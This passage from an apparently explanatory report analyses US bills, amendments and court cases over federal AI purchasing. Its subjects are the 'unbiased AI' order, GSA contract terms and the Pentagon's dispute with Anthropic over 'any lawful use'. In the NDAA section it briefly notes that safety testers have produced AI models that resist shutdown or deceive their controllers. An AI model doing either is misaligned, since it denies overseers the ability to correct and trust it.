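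GSA's 25% cap on decommissioning costs could also conflict with the bills. If removing Fernhill's chatbot cost $1.3 million on a $4 million order, the government would have to pay the $300,000 above the cap. The 2025 order mentions no cap, so GSA would probably have to raise or drop its limit under Patronis's bill. The same would be true under Blackburn's draft, unless OMB's guidance allowed a cap.

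Hageman's FAIR Act would regulate the agency's choice of model rather than the wording of the contract, so GSA could keep its clause. However, a vendor's promise of reasonable efforts would not prove that its model met the four principles, and the agency would need other evidence before buying it. GSA might get that evidence by using its right to demand documents and run its own bias tests. The bill would therefore make testing more important, and testing is the part of the GSA clause that vendors can least predict.

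### Where the proposals stand

Patronis introduced his bill with three Republican cosponsors, Mike Collins of Georgia, Claudia Tenney of New York and Erin Houchin of Indiana. The American Institute of Physics tracks science legislation, and its *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* (2025) lists five Republican cosponsors, no Democrats and no action after the introduction. Hageman introduced her bill on September 11, 2025, and Moore is its only cosponsor on record.

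Both bills went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and there was no sign of a hearing or vote on either by early December 2026. They will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Six supporters, counting Patronis, is few for a bill that would codify a Republican president's signature order when Republicans control the House. One likely reason is that the order was already in force, so members had little to gain by spending time on the bill.

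Blackburn seems never to have formally introduced her draft, although some law firms and news outlets wrote that she had. The published text leaves the bill number blank. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* reported in March that the draft had not gone to a committee, and no later record of an introduction has emerged. Blackburn said Trump had asked her to "take a shot" at a draft as a starting point for discussion. A White House spokesperson did not directly address her proposal when Roll Call asked about it.

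She was more confident a month later. In an interview with the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, she called her draft "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee". She listed two sets of protections for children that she would not give up in negotiations, but she did not list the purchasing rule (Mitchell, 2026, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*).

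By September, the Senate's main AI talks had shifted to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, rather than political bias. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks.

### Audits for everyone, or limits on officials?

Another part of Blackburn's draft undercuts Patronis's customer argument. Title VIII would require annual independent audits of "high-risk" AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Providers would have to send reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, within 180 days, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). They would also have to train relevant staff in ethics every year.

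A company could not avoid these audits by giving up federal contracts. If Fernhill's chatbot counted as high-risk, Fernhill would need an audit even if it sold only to private hospitals. The audit requirement would therefore regulate the private market, which Trump's order said the government should hesitate to do. The heading of Title VIII, "Bias mitigation and equity", would also fit in a Democratic bill.

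On March 20, 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House took a different approach in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a nonbinding list of requests to Congress. According to Latham & Watkins, the administration used the free speech section to ask Congress to bar the federal government from coercing technology companies to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons. It also asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try to censor expression or control information on AI platforms.

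Much of that section is consistent with Markey's position. The administration can reconcile it with the 2025 order only by treating a purchasing condition as a choice of product rather than as coercion.

Rep. Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act, H.R. 9279, would let citizens sue federal employees who injure them by interfering with AI outputs. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a June 11 introduction, a referral to the House Judiciary Committee and one Republican sponsor. In her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, she presents the bill as a companion to the 2025 order because both target AI that distorts facts to suit an ideology.

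The two may be hard to reconcile. The conduct her office lists includes efforts to "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI provider. A contracting officer who told Fernhill to remove ideological content or lose its contract would arguably be inducing a provider to change its outputs. The officer could reply that the government was only specifying what it wanted to buy. Hageman's own FAIR Act would put officers in that position by requiring them to reject models that fail its principles.

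Hageman's bill also prohibits more than the Constitution does, because it includes the word "encourage." Under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a White House aide who repeated Trump's call for companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" would not violate the Constitution, but the aide might violate the bill.

A narrower bill, the JAWBONE Act, has advanced further. Written by Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, it would allow lawsuits against agencies and officials who coerce private companies into suppressing protected speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on September 16 and that it covers providers of AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) defines "information" to include only lawful expression that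 the First Amendment protects. An AI company suing over pressure on its chatbot might therefore first have to show that the chatbot's answers are speech, which courts have not settled.

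## What has Congress done to limit what agencies may demand?

Members of Congress have mostly tried to limit what the Pentagon does with AI and to protect vendors that refuse certain uses. They have done much less about the 2025 order. It is not clear that any member has introduced a bill, amendment or spending restriction aimed at it, and none of the main proposals of 2026 would have repealed it. One likely reason is that the order has had no public victim comparable to Anthropic.

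### A repeal bill for a different order

House Democrats did try to repeal another of Trump's AI orders, a December 2025 order against state AI laws, through the GUARDRAILS Act (H.R. 8031). MeriTalk reported that the order directed the attorney general to challenge such laws in court and put some states' federal broadband money at risk. Don Beyer of Virginia led the bill, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a Senate companion. AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026) lists 35 Democratic cosponsors, no Republicans and no action after the bill's introduction on March 20, 2026.

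A bill to nullify the 2025 order could be as short as Patronis's bill to codify it. The bill could state in one sentence that the order has no legal effect, and sponsors of such bills often add a second barring agencies from spending money to carry out the order.

If Congress only repealed the order, vendors would still be bound by contracts they had already signed, and Trump could issue a similar order the next day because the 1949 purchasing act would still give him the authority. For a lasting change, Congress would have to forbid the condition itself, for example by barring agencies from judging an LLM on its ideology.

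### The Pentagon's demand

A dispute over a different contract term led to votes in Congress. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This term conflicted with Anthropic's bans on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

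Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarizing the later appeals court opinion, gives this sequence of events. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump announced his ban on Anthropic, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, both on social media. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither cited any legal authority.

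Anthropic then received two letters on March 4 giving the legal basis. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, one letter relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which deals with the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive defense system. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 procurement security law, which covers tampering by "any person". On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

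Judge Lin's August ruling against the first designation included a permanent injunction, according to *supply chain risk*, a collection of Techdirt posts (Gellis and Masnick, 2026). Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation in September. The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would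 probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The judges disagreed partly about what the 2018 law means. Congress could amend it to say that a restriction the vendor openly discloses is not a supply chain risk.

### The amendment that failed

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, tried something similar on the day Anthropic received the letters. The House Financial Services Committee was working on renewing the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Hegseth had threatened to use that law to make Anthropic remove its safeguards, according to *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture* (2026), from Liccardo's office.

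Liccardo's amendment would have barred agencies from blacklisting a company that refuses to deploy high-risk technology in situations that could harm US citizens. The committee rejected it 16–25, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Liccardo's office says the vote followed party lines.

In his speech, Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon may ignore a vendor's advice or buy from a competitor, but he objected that it had punished Anthropic for asking for limits. Judge Lin relied on much the same distinction nearly six months later.

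Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, called the amendment "out of place" in a law that both parties usually support, and said Congress had not "figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body". That is a reasonable argument against rushing an amendment, but the executive branch had imposed its own terms without waiting for Congress to settle its AI policy, so delay left the Pentagon's policy in place.

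The committee's chairman, French Hill of Arkansas, said the Defense Production Act should be about managing scarcity, and he worried about "undercutting all government authority". He also argued that defense purchases will always involve uses someone dislikes, and that this does not make the government retaliatory. His argument holds for an ordinary lost contract, but Liccardo had already conceded that point. Hill did not explain why a customer that can buy elsewhere would also need to blacklist the vendor.

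Republicans may have supported the blacklisting less than the vote suggests. Hill and Davidson both said they wanted to keep working with Liccardo on AI policy. In NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, named Anthropic among the companies he wanted "in our toolbox" against China. But the Republicans NOTUS interviewed did not directly take a position on Hegseth's demand.

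### Letters to Anthropic's competitors

Later in March, six Democratic senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which seemed ready to accept the term Anthropic had refused. Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, led the group, with Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly, Elissa Slotkin, Tim Kaine and Chris Coons. All of the companies except Amazon Web Services had also received Markey's letters in 2025.

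Unlike Markey, Warner's group asked questions and requested answers by April 3, 2026. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements*, the senators asked what human oversight the Pentagon's use of the models would have and what would prevent mass surveillance of Americans. They also asked when a company might go along with an unlawful use and whether it would have to tell Congress.

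The senators made a more commercial argument than Markey, writing that an any-lawful-use standard creates "unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty" for American companies. The legal uncertainty is over who decides what is lawful. The senators accused the Pentagon of routinely sidelining military lawyers during its strikes in Latin America. If they are right, the department could largely decide for itself what counts as lawful.

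The senators conceded that Congress is ultimately responsible for setting rules on military AI. They argued that companies can reasonably set their own until it does. But six senators in the minority cannot force a company to reply, and the companies had obvious reasons not to criticize a large customer.

### Changing what is lawful

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also tried to limit the Pentagon directly. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) announced her AI Guardrails Act on March 17. The act would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

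Together, these bans would make an any-lawful-use term much narrower, though none of them concerns a vendor's contract. A vendor that accepted the term would no longer be agreeing to let the Pentagon spy on Americans with its model. Anthropic would get much of what it wanted, and Congress would not have to decide whether vendors may set such limits themselves. But the vendor would still have to trust the government to obey the law, and it could not refuse lawful uses that it found objectionable.

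Slotkin then got limits on the Pentagon's AI use into the Senate committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, for fiscal 2027. She saw their inclusion in the starting text as a sign of agreement between the parties, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Gillibrand introduced a similar bill shortly before the committee met.

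The Senate Armed Services Committee also adopted an amendment from Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. As Small Wars Journal explains, the amendment would codify Directive 3000.09, a 2023 Pentagon policy that requires human oversight of autonomous weapons. On June 5, Trump had told the Pentagon to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and update the directive within 90 days. If the policy became law, the Pentagon could no longer change it on its own. Kelly's amendment would therefore also narrow what counts as a lawful use.

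The committee approved the whole bill 18–9 on June 11. Slotkin and Kelly both voted no, even though it contained their provisions. Slotkin objected to the $1.15 trillion budget and the bill's silence on the war in Iran (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin statement on voting no in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Kelly also cited the cost. The 18–9 count is therefore a poor measure of support for the AI limits. Some Republicans must have accepted them, since Republicans have the majority on the committee.

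The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version 44–12 on June 4, with every Republican in favor. According to MeriTalk, its AI provisions include a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models faster. These would change how the Pentagon buys and manages AI but would not restrict what it may demand from a vendor.

House Democrats proposed further limits for the floor debate. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026), by Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it. It would also have barred advanced systems shown to be capable of resisting shutdown or materially deceiving the people controlling them without human authorization. Read literally, the second ban could exclude many current models, because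 safety testers have often produced such behavior in experiments.

Janelle Bynum of Oregon wanted the Pentagon to demand more from vendors. Her *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have required every contractor whose product uses AI to supply a machine-readable inventory of its models, training data, hardware and safety filters, and to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. That is much more than the basic documents OMB's memo requires.

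The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor. It allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. It is unclear whether Foushee's or Bynum's proposal got a vote.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president, and in early December it was still unclear whether that text would include Slotkin's and Kelly's limits.

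### What a model says and what a vendor forbids

GSA's March draft contained both a neutrality requirement and a term allowing the government to use the AI for any lawful purpose. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the two could conflict. A developer may make its model refuse questions it cannot answer reliably. If the government overrides those refusals, it may get answers that violate the clause's truthfulness requirement.

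Members of Congress have treated these demands as separate issues. The Republican bills to codify the 2025 order address a model's answers, while Liccardo, Warner and Slotkin focused on how the government uses a model. Limits on use have attracted at least some Republican support in the Senate, but the fight over neutrality has stayed almost entirely partisan.

The legal arguments differ too. A neutrality term regulates the content of answers, so a company can at least argue that it restricts speech. An any-lawful-use term mainly governs what a customer may do with a product, so a vendor that refuses it has a weaker First Amendment claim. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic rested on retaliation, not on a right to set contract terms.

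Suppose Fernhill, the hypothetical chatbot vendor, also sells the Pentagon a tool for searching documents. Fernhill's usage policy forbids tracking individual Americans, but the Pentagon insists on a contract term allowing any lawful use.

| Proposal | Effect on Fernhill's Pentagon sale | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Liccardo's amendment | The Pentagon could buy elsewhere but could not blacklist Fernhill for refusing a harmful use | Failed in committee, 16–25 |
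| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | The Pentagon could not use the tool to spy on Americans, whatever the contract allowed | Introduced; limits on AI use are in the Senate committee's NDAA |
| Foushee's amendment | The Pentagon could not pay for the tool's use in surveillance that would need a warrant | Offered for the House floor |
| Bynum's amendment | Fernhill would have to list its models, data and safety filters | Offered for the House floor |

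None of these would change the neutrality requirement for the benefits chatbot that Fernhill sells to a civilian agency.

### Options for the new majority

*Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. If the GUARDRAILS Act and the AI Guardrails Act don't pass before the current Congress ends, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

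Hearings are the easiest option because they need a majority in only one chamber and the president cannot veto them. A committee could question OMB and GSA officials under oath and subpoena the results of their bias tests. The administration could resist, and a court fight over documents can take years. But hearings could produce evidence vendors now lack for a lawsuit, such as whether agencies reject left-wing slant more readily than right-wing slant.

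Congress could stop agencies from applying the unbiased AI principles without repealing the order, by barring them from spending money to do so. Such restrictions usually begin "None of the funds", as Foushee's amendment does. The restriction would have to cover every agency's money, since one limited to the defense budget would not affect civilian purchases.

Trump could veto a spending bill that contained such a restriction, but he would risk a partial government shutdown. Democrats would share that risk if they refused to drop the restriction. These restrictions usually last only one fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the defense spending bill for the fiscal year that began on October 1 was still a committee draft in mid-November, so the new majority may get an early chance to try one.

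The NDAA could carry a more permanent limit. Congress passes one every year and has also used it to set purchasing rules for civilian agencies. The fiscal 2019 act, for example, barred the whole government from buying Huawei equipment. The president could veto the bill, but the veto would be harder to sustain. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, and Congress overrode him with many Republican votes. Republicans would be much less likely to help override a veto over "woke AI", so Democrats would probably have a better chance of passing limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

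A separate repeal bill would be the most direct option and the easiest for Trump to stop. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. After a veto, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. The GUARDRAILS Act had no Republican cosponsors. A repeal bill that was certain to fail could still put members on record about the 2025 order if the majority brought it to a vote.
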